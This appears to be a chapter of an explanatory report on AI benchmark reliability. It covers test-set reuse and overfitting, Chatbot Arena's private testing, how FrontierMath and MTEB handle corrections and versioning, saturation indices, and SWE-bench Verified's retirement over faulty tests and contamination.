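This is strong evidence against serious overfitting. The team also found that it could almost restore the original scores by using only the easiest of its candidate photographs, which supports the view that the new test was harder. But the finding is also a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures. Although the team tried carefully to repeat ImageNet's procedure, the best model of 2018 scored about the same on the new test as the 2013 winner had on the original, when models were allowed five guesses per photograph.

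The submission limit can't explain much of the ranking's stability. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the validation set because most researchers had developed and tested their models on it, and anyone could download its labels and use them without limit. On the new set, NASNet moved from fourth place to first, and another model lost its narrow lead of 0.4 points over it. A limit is therefore most useful in contests like the one between Baidu, Google and Microsoft, where the gaps between the leaders are smaller than the new test could measure.

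### The Kaggle competitions

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are only two benchmarks, and both consist of photographs. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) uses a larger sample, drawn from Kaggle contests. Each contest randomly splits its test items into a public part, used for the scores entrants see during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. Entrants submit predictions for every item without knowing which part it belongs to. If they overfit to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public scores.

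The team studied 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. In 33 of these, public and private scores rose together and were nearly equal. The exception was a contest on robots recognising floor surfaces, whose organisers confirmed that they hadn't properly randomised the data split.

Roelofs and colleagues then looked at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting would do the most harm. Two more contests stood out, one with a public test of 90 items and one with about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Both fit the theory, which predicts overfitting when *n* is small, because recordings from the same person are too alike to count as separate items. In the large contests, any overfitting raised accuracy by about one point or less. The gaps between public and private scores were still larger than chance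 alone would usually produce, especially among the best submissions. Some adaptation may have occurred, although similar models entered by different teams could create the same pattern.

Many specialists hadn't expected reuse to do so little harm. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which recommends competitions as a way to test generative AI, describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by this.

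Kaggle may be a favourable case, because its entrants know that the private score decides the prize and so have good reason not to chase small gains in the public one. Kaggle also limits how often they can submit. On an ordinary leaderboard, the public score goes into the paper or press release, and nobody checks it against a private set afterwards.

Automated tuning is a harder test, since a computer will try hundreds of settings without checking whether a good result was luck. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined such searches and found that tuning on validation data made the final choice worse on new data in about 40% of them.

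### Why the rankings lasted

The first of Hardt and Recht's two explanations is that models resemble each other. They call two models ζ-similar if the chance that the weaker one is right on an item that the stronger one gets wrong is at most ζ. When ζ is small, the same items are mostly easy for both models, so a new model's score reveals little about the hidden answers beyond what older scores already revealed. Researchers mostly submit variations on a few designs, unlike attackers who choose answers by coin toss and so submit unrelated sets of answers.

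The second explanation is that researchers pay attention to a result mainly when it beats the best one so far, and usually publish only if the improvement is substantial. In effect, they follow the same rule as the Ladder. Hardt and Recht don't think the two explanations account for everything. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites another theoretical result, that overfitting to a test is harder when there are many possible answers, as in ImageNet, which has 1,000.

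In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2026) concludes more broadly from this work that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, and that the accuracy figures matter less because they don't carry over to other data. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test sets on the internet against statisticians' advice to lock them away, yet the rankings held up. The essay cites ImageNot, a dataset built from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

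Every design in that experiment learned from the same training data, which Hardt thinks is no longer true of language models. Outsiders don't know what web text each developer has used for training. One model may score higher because its training data included more material like the test. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. It can happen even if the model never saw the test questions, so removing them from the training data wouldn't solve the problem.

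His remedy is to train every model briefly on the same examples of the task before testing it, so that all have the same preparation. His group tried this with the multiple-choice test MMLU in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Newer models had seemed to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. After the adjustment, old and new models followed the same trend, so the newer models' apparent advantage had come from preparation for that kind of test.

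The argument is convincing for comparisons of training methods. It is less useful to someone choosing a model to buy, who will get the model already prepared for the test and may not care how it learned the material. The remedy is also hard to apply to commercial models, because an outside steward usually can't retrain them without the developer's help.

Hardt also sees a problem with combining many tasks into one ranking, as language-model benchmarks often do, because adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest. As models become better than the people who check their answers, stewards also want to use other models as judges, but Hardt notes that these judges favour themselves. When the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best possible statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers that people have checked.

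### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, avoids a fixed test set altogether. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

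P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S*_B − *S*_A)/400))

A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of its contests, and one with a lead of 11 points about 51.6%.

These contests have no answers to memorise, but access still matters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of them, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than competitors' models. They disclose this, and a competitor has a motive to find faults and the experience to recognise them.

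"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The paper found no private tests by university laboratories.

The site also showed some companies' models to visitors far more often. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the highest share for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. A company that runs its own model receives every request visitors send to that model, so more contests mean more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received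 29.7%. Another 41 models that were fully open source received 8.9%.

The team trained a small model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from none to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. *Design*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, notes more generally that entrants can exploit a test whose items constantly change if they can still learn what kind of items to expect.

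Finally, the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their makers, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. About two-thirds of the 205 were open models. Removals can distort a ranking because Bradley–Terry scores depend on chains of comparisons. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, the method can rank A above C without a direct contest, but such rankings become unreliable when too many of the models in between are removed.

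### What private testing is worth

The site's operators, who now call it Arena, disputed much of this:

| Point | Singh and colleagues | The operators |
|---|---|---|
| Who could test privately | A few favoured companies | Any provider, if the site had capacity |
| Gain from testing many versions | 50 to 100 points in simulations | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking with new votes |
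| Two identical copies of a model | Scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them | A difference within the margin of error |
| Open models' share of the data | 29.7% plus 8.9% | 40.9% |

The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions, since the study's two figures add up to 38.6%. The simulations are the study's weakest evidence. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another about 50 points from 20. The operators point out that the result depends on how much variation between versions the researchers chose to assume.

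The identical copies are more informative. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about ten. With errors that large, a company that enters 27 equally good versions and publishes the best score can expect a false gain of about 20 points. The operators are right that this gain fades as visitors keep voting, but a company announces its score on the day of release, when the gain is largest.

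A company can also gain by choosing a version that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. If part of that gap reflects a real difference, new votes would not remove that part. The operators think this is how the system should work. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they said it is good if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Singh and colleagues see it as overfitting to one website. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Arena votes measure how well a version wins votes there, but can't establish whether it is better at anything else, which is a question of construct validity.

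Llama 4 is the clearest example of the danger. Meta's leaderboard entry was a version it had tuned to appeal to voters, not the one the public could download. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that "Meta should have made it clearer" that the model was customized. The operators added the downloadable version to the site and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves.

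Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score, including those from private tests; limit each provider to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time; remove open and closed models at equal rates; choose contests according to which scores are most uncertain; and list every model it removes. The operators promised that if a provider tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark the score as "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. By the middle of 2025, the site, then called LMArena, had also promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. The policy still let providers test several versions privately, with no fixed limit on the number.

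Publishing every private score would remove the selection problem, but it might also discourage companies from testing unreleased models. A less strict rule would be to print each score with the number of versions tested. Readers could then estimate how much of a narrow lead might be due to luck, and companies would not have to reveal anything about the models they rejected.

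## Changing a benchmark while keeping scores comparable

A published score also has to name the version of the benchmark that produced it, because corrections, new items and software updates can all move it. Two scores belong to the same version only if six things stayed fixed between them:

1. the items, meaning both the set of questions and their wording;
2. the answer key;
3. the metric, including how it treats blank answers;
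4. the prompt and working conditions, such as which tools a model may use and how long it may work;
5. the scoring code, which reads each answer and compares it with the key;
6. the judge, if a person or another model decides which answers count as correct.

The conditions under which a model is tested are easy to overlook, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists them in unusual detail. A model submits its answer to each mathematics problem as a short Python program, which may run for up to 30 seconds. The model can use up to 1,000,000 tokens (fragments of words) per problem, counting what it reads and what it writes, and must answer once it reaches 660,000. The page also gives the version numbers of eight software libraries, because the same program can behave differently under another version.

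Scores reported under the same benchmark name are not always comparable. OpenAI tested its o3 model on an early set of 180 FrontierMath problems, while Epoch AI later used 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives this as one possible reason why the two organisations got different results. OpenAI may also have given the model more computing time or better supporting software.

### Corrections, extensions and replacements

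A correction repairs or removes faulty items, and the benchmark still measures the same thing. An extension adds items, languages or tasks but keeps the old ones unchanged, so scores on the old part remain comparable even though the overall average doesn't. A replacement is a new test under a related name, like each new edition of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, and old scores don't carry over to it. Users may not be able to tell from a version number alone which kind of change was made, a problem that also arises with MLCommons' successive jailbreak releases.

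Even a pure correction can move scores a long way. Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 100 items have wrong keys. A model solves 60 of the 80 sound items, and the scoring code marks it wrong on all 20 others, so it scores 60%. The steward then fixes 15 of the keys and drops the other five items. The model had in fact solved nine of the 15, so it now scores 69 out of 95, or 72.6%, without having changed. In general,

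new score = (*S* + *g* − *l*) / (*N* − *d*)

where *S* is the number of items the model got credit for before, *g* is the number of credits it gains, *l* is the number it loses, *N* is the original number of items and *d* is the number dropped. A model loses a credit if it had matched a wrong key, or if the steward drops an item it had solved.

The score also depends on the choice of repair. If the steward had dropped all 20 faulty items, the model would have scored 60 out of 80, or 75%.

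Suppose a second model solved 62 of the sound items and four of the 15 repaired ones. It led the first model by 62% to 60% on the old version but trails it by 69.5% to 72.6% on the new one. Comparing the second model's old score with the first model's new one would give a gap of more than ten points, but the gap on the new version is about three.

A steward can work out in advance whether a correction could reverse a ranking. Correcting one item's answer key shifts the gap between two models by at most two items. The gap shifts by two when the leader had matched the wrong key and the other model had given the right answer. Dropping an item shifts the gap by at most one. If a steward corrects *c* keys and drops *d* items, a lead of more than 2*c* + *d* items cannot be reversed.

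Researchers can't reliably compare scores from before and after a change unless the benchmark's steward describes what changed. On 10 October 2019 ImageNet announced in two sentences that it had updated the 2012 test set and that the new data were on Kaggle and its own download page. The notice included no version number, no list of changed photographs, and no advice about old scores. The harm was probably small, because most researchers reported results on the validation photographs instead. But someone comparing a test score from 2015 with one from 2020 can't tell from the announcement whether the two models were scored on the same test set.

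### The FrontierMath correction of June 2026

Epoch AI made a much larger correction in public. On 11 May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned users that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores once people had checked them. It released version 2 a month later, on 12 June, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The benchmark has two parts, with the hardest problems in Tier 4:

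| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Left unchanged | 172 | 31 | 203 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The final share of faulty problems was higher than the share flagged in May, so the rest of the review must have found errors that had not been flagged by then. Some errors probably remain. An AI reviewer is most likely to notice an error when it can work through the problem and reach a different answer, so it is most likely to miss mistakes in the hardest problems.

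Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It reported that models ranked in a similar order on the new version but scored higher across the board. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record with 50% and 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

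Much of the rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% to Fable 5's 87% could be due to the correction, so the difference should not be read as 37 points of progress. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1–3 meant that it had solved about 145 of the 290 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, and at most 172 of those 290 were sound. If every faulty problem counted against the model, it had solved at least 84% of the sound ones. This is an extreme assumption, because GPT-5.4 Pro may have matched some wrong answer keys, and some problems may have had a flawed statement but a usable answer.

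The ranking barely changed, which is consistent with the audits of ImageNet, where correcting labels also changed the scores more than the order of the models. The errors mainly misled people who took the 50% score to mean that GPT-5.4 Pro couldn't solve half of these problems.

### How MTEB keeps track of changes

FrontierMath has one steward and a few hundred problems. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is harder to keep consistent because so many people change it. It tests models that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Search engines can use these numbers to find relevant documents. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 170 people have contributed and that one extension alone covers over 250 languages.

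A single version number would not tell users which part had changed, so the maintainers version four parts separately:

| Part | What its version fixes | Typical reason for a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The evaluation procedure | A different way of sampling examples |
| Dataset | One exact copy of the data | Mislabeled or duplicate examples |
| Model | One copy of the model, or one release of a commercial service | An update by the developer |
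| Code | The software that runs the tests | New features and bug fixes |

Each published result includes the versions of the data, model and code used to produce it. The maintainers also fix the random starting points of tests that involve chance, such as sorting texts into clusters, so that a second run gives the same score.

When somebody corrects a dataset, the old task stays available and the corrected one gets a new name. In May 2025 the contributor AlexeyVatolin (2025) cleaned classification datasets and submitted each as a new task ending in ".v2". A reviewer asked for a description of each change, with the percentages of empty texts, duplicates and leaked test items removed. The entry for one corrected task, in which models judge the sentiment of lines of poetry, lists the earlier task and a 40-character code that identifies the exact copy of the data.

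Anyone can propose a new task. According to MTEB's *Adding a Dataset*, a contributor does the following:

1. They write a short program that defines the task, and describe the data's source, language, licence and metric.
2. They calculate basic statistics, which reveal duplicates, very short texts or too few examples.
3. They run two specified models on the task and check that the scores are neither nearly perfect nor close to random guessing.
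4. They submit the code and results as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect, and explain what gap the task fills.
5. An organiser or experienced contributor reviews it and may ask for changes.

Software also checks every proposal for missing information and wrongly formatted data, which saves the reviewers time. This process comes closer to meeting the three conditions for "community-maintained" than FrontierMath does, because outsiders change the test itself through a written procedure.

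By default, the leaderboard ranks models by Borda count, a voting method in which a model earns points on each task for every model it beats. A new entry can therefore change the order of older models, a weakness Hardt sees in combined rankings, and careful versioning can't prevent this. Scores on individual tasks stay comparable.

### What went wrong at MTEB

MTEB's code has three-part version numbers. The first part should change when new code is incompatible with old code, the second when the maintainers add tasks or data without affecting existing results, and the third when they fix bugs or documentation. The maintainers openly acknowledge that, while reworking the code to support more languages, they released incompatible changes under version numbers meant for small ones.

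This made extra work for users. In *Zero shot* (x-tabdeveloping, 2025), a public discussion among contributors, a developer of the Arctic Embed models complained that his team had to relearn the official scripts almost from scratch every couple of months, although the datasets and metrics were the same. His team's own copy of the tests from the previous May still ran without trouble. Kenneth Enevoldsen, a maintainer, agreed with nearly everything he wrote.

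In October, MTEB (2025) announced a rebuilt package, designed so that the maintainers could add features without breaking users' programs. The package has since reached version 2.27.22 on MTEB's release page. Under the maintainers' rule, any incompatible change requires a new first number, so the unchanged 2 implies that they have made none since the rebuild, though they have broken that rule before.

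MTEB's leaderboard used to copy the scores that developers posted on their models' web pages. When the maintainers replaced these with results that others could verify, they found that many models needed special handling. Some expect "query:" in front of a search request and "passage:" in front of a document. The BGE models scored far below their reported results until MTEB's code could add such prefixes. The reported scores had been achievable, but only with a prompt that the benchmark had not specified. Developers now have to supply code that runs the model correctly, and other people can question a result before the maintainers accept it.

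The third mistake was a filter meant to reward models that had not trained for the test. Chung and colleagues define a zero-shot score as

*z* = 1 − *n*_train / *n*_total

where *n*_train is the number of the benchmark's datasets that a model trained on, and *n*_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark. Training on a dataset's training portion is not cheating, but it is the kind of preparation that Hardt warns about. The leaderboard at first showed only models with a score of 100% and models whose developers had not disclosed their training data. A developer who admitted to training on one dataset disappeared from view, while one who disclosed nothing stayed. During the discussion, one contributor had warned that showing the undisclosed models would encourage secrecy. Enevoldsen feared that hiding them would leave the table too empty and drive users elsewhere. After complaints, the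 maintainers replaced the filter with more detailed information about each model.

### What a version number promises

Version numbers mean different things in different benchmarks. Under the *Versioning and releases* rules of RiverBench, a benchmark suite for data-processing software, results are mostly not comparable if the versions differ by more than the last number. In MTEB, a change in the middle number should leave existing results valid.

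FrontierMath followed neither convention. When Epoch AI raised the token limit for models tenfold in November 2025, it changed the version to 1.1.0. In January 2026 it repaired two Tier 4 problems and changed the version from 1.1.3 to 1.1.4. Those two problems are worth 4.2 percentage points on a private set of 48, enough to reorder models with close scores, but the new version number looks like one for a minor bug fix. Two earlier changes to the last digit were only for updates to a piece of software. Epoch AI also keeps a changelog, which is more informative than the version number.

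### Four ways to link versions

After a change, a steward has four main ways to relate old results to new ones.

| Method | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a frozen snapshot of the old version | An archive of the test and its scores | New models have no score on the old version |
| Re-score saved outputs | Every model's original answers | The questions, prompt or working conditions changed |
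| Re-run old models | Working copies of the models, and money | A developer has withdrawn or altered a model |
| Compare models on common anchor items | Items that are identical in both versions, with results for each | The anchors are few, leaked or unlike the rest |

Keeping a snapshot takes the least work and protects the historical record. Epoch AI still publishes version 1 of FrontierMath, and MTEB keeps a "Legacy Leaderboard" running beside the current one. But snapshots don't stop other people from mixing versions. In *Embeddings* (2026), a comparison of embedding models, the independent website CodeSOTA withdrew rows from an earlier table because the table had combined MTEB scores from "unidentified snapshots" and mislabeled some columns. The site now advises readers to record the exact version, the revision of each task, and the averaging method.

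Re-scoring is the best method when only the answer key or the scoring code is wrong. One of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI repaired in January 2026 had a faulty grader. Epoch regraded the models' saved answers, without rerunning any models, and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. This method works only if the steward has saved answers as well as scores. MTEB didn't add an option to save answers until its 2025 rebuild.

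The other problem had an error in its statement, so the old answers were to a different question. Epoch AI re-ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it. Skipping the weaker models was sensible because each could have gained at most one problem, or 2.1 points, and a model that had solved no more than four of 48 was unlikely to solve this one.

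The tenfold increase in the token allowance in November 2025 was harder to handle. Models had increasingly been running out of tokens, so the increase could affect results on any problem. Epoch AI re-ran a selection of recent, strong models, while older ones kept their scores from the smaller allowance. A graph that includes both groups may exaggerate progress, since the newer models also had more tokens to use.

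Re-running a model is not always possible, and a second run may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. Chung and colleagues point out that testers of a commercial model have to trust that the company is still serving the same model under the same name. Connection failures can also affect scores. When Epoch AI first tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of the 290 problems failed even after at least ten retries each, and Epoch marked them wrong. A later run did not have these failures. Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4 came from a run in which eight of the 48 problems had connection errors, most of which counted as wrong answers.

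If an old model no longer exists and nobody saved its answers, a steward may still have its results for each item. In that case, the only direct link between its scores and those on the new version is the anchor items, which appear unchanged in both versions. School exam designers likewise repeat some questions from one year to the next to find out whether the new exam is harder.

FrontierMath's correction left 172 anchors in Tiers 1–3. If two models each solve about 80% of them, and we treat their results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

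√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 172) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

With Tier 4's 31 anchors, it is about ten points, too much to separate most leading models. The unchanged problems are also not a random sample, because they are the ones in which reviewers found no error, and they may be easier than the rest. Contamination is a further problem when items are public, because the anchors have been available longer than the new items.

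### Continuous updating or stable releases?

*DeepFact* has the strongest evidence for updating a benchmark continuously. Its researchers asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% of those right. The researchers then introduced a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

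1. A model checks every claim and labels it supported, inconclusive or contradictory.
2. Where its label differs from the benchmark's, it submits evidence for its own.
3. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons recorded for the existing label and accepts the better case.
4. The steward updates the benchmark and only then calculates the model's score.

The specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 90.9% over four rounds, with increasingly capable models as challengers. *DeepFact* concludes that experts are much more reliable as auditors than when they label a claim once, unaided. The improvement is large, but the researchers made most of the hidden tests by inserting an error into a real sentence, and such errors may be easier to settle than a real scientific dispute.

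The procedure also favours the model under test. A model challenges only labels that differ from its own answers, so each successful challenge raises its score, while wrong labels that match its answers go unchallenged. A steward can reduce this unfairness by re-scoring all earlier models after each update. Re-scoring takes little compute for DeepFact because each saved answer is one of three labels. On FrontierMath, where a single problem may take hundreds of thousands of tokens, re-running every model after every correction would take a great deal of compute.

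Stable releases have the opposite drawback, because known errors stay in the scores until the next release. Epoch AI handled this well in May 2026 by warning users of the errors a month before it had corrected scores. Version 2 has also been stable, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) still listed only the June release on 17 November.

For most benchmarks, it is better to publish confirmed errors immediately but change the official scores only in numbered releases. The limit of 2*c* + *d* items can help a steward decide how long to wait. Two wrong keys can't overturn a ten-item lead, so they can wait for the next scheduled release. FrontierMath's 123 corrected problems in Tiers 1–3 could in theory have overturned any lead, so they justified a new version immediately. Continuous updating makes more sense when experts often get the answers wrong at first and the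 steward can re-score every model from saved outputs.

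## When to retire a benchmark

Some benchmarks aren't worth another version. Either the steward or a user can retire one without deleting anything. The ImageNet organisers, for example, kept their test server running after the contest ended.

There are four good reasons to retire a benchmark, and each calls for different evidence.

| Reason | What has gone wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best models score too close together to rank | Scores with margins of error, and an estimate of the highest score a model could honestly reach |
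| Contamination | Models met the items or answers in training | Models that can recite the items, and lower scores on new items of the same kind |
| Uncorrectable faults | Many items are wrong, and nobody can repair or replace them | An expert audit that includes items the models pass |
| A question that no longer matters | A good score doesn't tell users what they now want to know | A comparison with the work users care about |

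Limits in model ability, grading errors and contamination are easy to confuse. If the leading models are all stuck at 80%, they may have reached the limit of their ability, or correct answers to a fifth of the items may be marked wrong. Contamination can hide either problem by raising scores above what a model could reach without having seen the test items.

### Measuring saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic attempt to measure saturation. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but could still be much higher, they call the benchmark stagnated. The definition leaves out human performance, because two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

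They calculate a saturation index from the scores of the five best models. If *s*₁ is the best score, *s*₅ is the fifth best and *n* is the number of test items, then:

SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*)

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

index = exp(−*R*²)

*R* is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores relative to the gap that chance could produce. The index is close to 1 when *R* is small and close to 0 when *R* is large. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, which gives an *R* of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. The team describes an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

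Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks. Most of these appeared in at least five of 61 reports that model developers published between 2022 and 2025, and the rest came from highly cited papers and targeted searches. The researchers also examined 14 properties related to saturation, such as age, size, language, answer format and who wrote the items. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

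The figure of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. A standard error would normally use *n*, but the team used √*n* so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. This treats Math-500 as if it had about 22 problems. If all 500 are counted, its *R* rises to 1.4 and its index falls to 0.14, which the team would call low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across the whole sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order from most to least saturated hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

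The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose operators regularly replace its questions, got an index of 0.99 when its best models scored about 79%. The team interprets this as stagnation. A steward who retired LiveBench because of its index might lose a test that would start to distinguish models again after the next technical advance.

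### Do hidden answers or expert authors help?

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that expert curation makes a benchmark more resistant to saturation. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated models after years of use. They found no such benefit from hiding the test data, because public and private benchmarks were similarly saturated. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with free-form answers, and multilingual tests seemed to hold up better mostly because they were newer.

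Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so they provide very little evidence about whether hiding data helps prevent saturation. About half of the 60 were saturated, so if privacy made no difference, all four private benchmarks would escape saturation by chance about 6% of the time. Even that result would have been only weak evidence that privacy helps. The private benchmarks actually had an ordinary record, which is also weak evidence that privacy doesn't help.

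The finding about experts is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the team acknowledges that age still confounds the comparison. Experts probably also write harder questions, and a harder test takes longer to saturate whoever wrote it. When the team put all the properties into one statistical model, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors. The effect of the number of items is partly built into the index, since a larger *n* gives a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap in scores.

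An observational study like this compares, at one point in time, benchmarks that different people built for different purposes. It can't show what would have happened to a particular benchmark if its steward had hidden the answers or hired experts. A steward could test the effect of secrecy by writing a single pool of questions, publishing a random half, and tracking the scores on both halves for a few years.

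Saturation can also be good news. If a test is valid and the best models get nearly everything right, they can do the task, so the steward retires the benchmark.

### SWE-bench Verified, from repair to retirement

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming for about 18 months, and its users have given all four reasons for retiring it. Princeton researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task starts from a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the report and the project's code, and has to write a patch. The scoring software then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, to check that the patch fixes the problem and hasn't broken anything else.

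The hidden tests came from the programmers who had fixed the original problems, and the tests often required details that the problem report didn't mention. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and paid 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks. Three developers examined each task, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject a correct patch and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. In all, 68.3% failed. OpenAI published 500 of the rest in August 2024, along with the developers' annotations.

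GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on the new version. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the developers had evidently removed many tasks that were impossible rather than just hard. They also warned in the announcement that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, since the projects were public.

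By early 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was improving slowly, having risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On 23 February, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it asked other developers to do the same.

### The second audit

OpenAI had gone back to the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

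- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular way of writing the solution. One task asks for a new feature in a code-checking tool, but the tests fail unless the patch contains a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, while its tests cover three.
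- Another 5.1% had other faults.

In 2024, three developers reviewed each SWE-bench Verified task and still missed many flaws. Olivia Watkins, one of OpenAI's evaluators, says in the Latent Space podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* that bad tests are much easier to spot once a capable model has made a serious attempt at the task. The reviewer can then ask why a good patch failed.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which the team picked because o3, a strong model, kept failing them. Faults are most likely in such tasks. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover tasks that o3 usually passed, and some of those may have tests that accept bad patches.

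The plateau at 80.9% was below the benchmark's ceiling. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. If no model could pass any of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which would explain the plateau. A score of 93.9% means about 470 solved tasks, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than 50 of the 82. It may have remembered the original fixes or guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or the engineers may have been too pessimistic.

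### What the leaks prove

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked nearly impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned "edit_only", a setting introduced in a later version of the software. The tests required that setting, but the task description didn't mention it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorization of every task. GPT-5 was given the description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. A separate model rated how much each answer revealed, and another check on the most revealing answers made sure that GPT-5's prompts had not supplied the information. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini produced one task's description and fix when given only its identification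 number.

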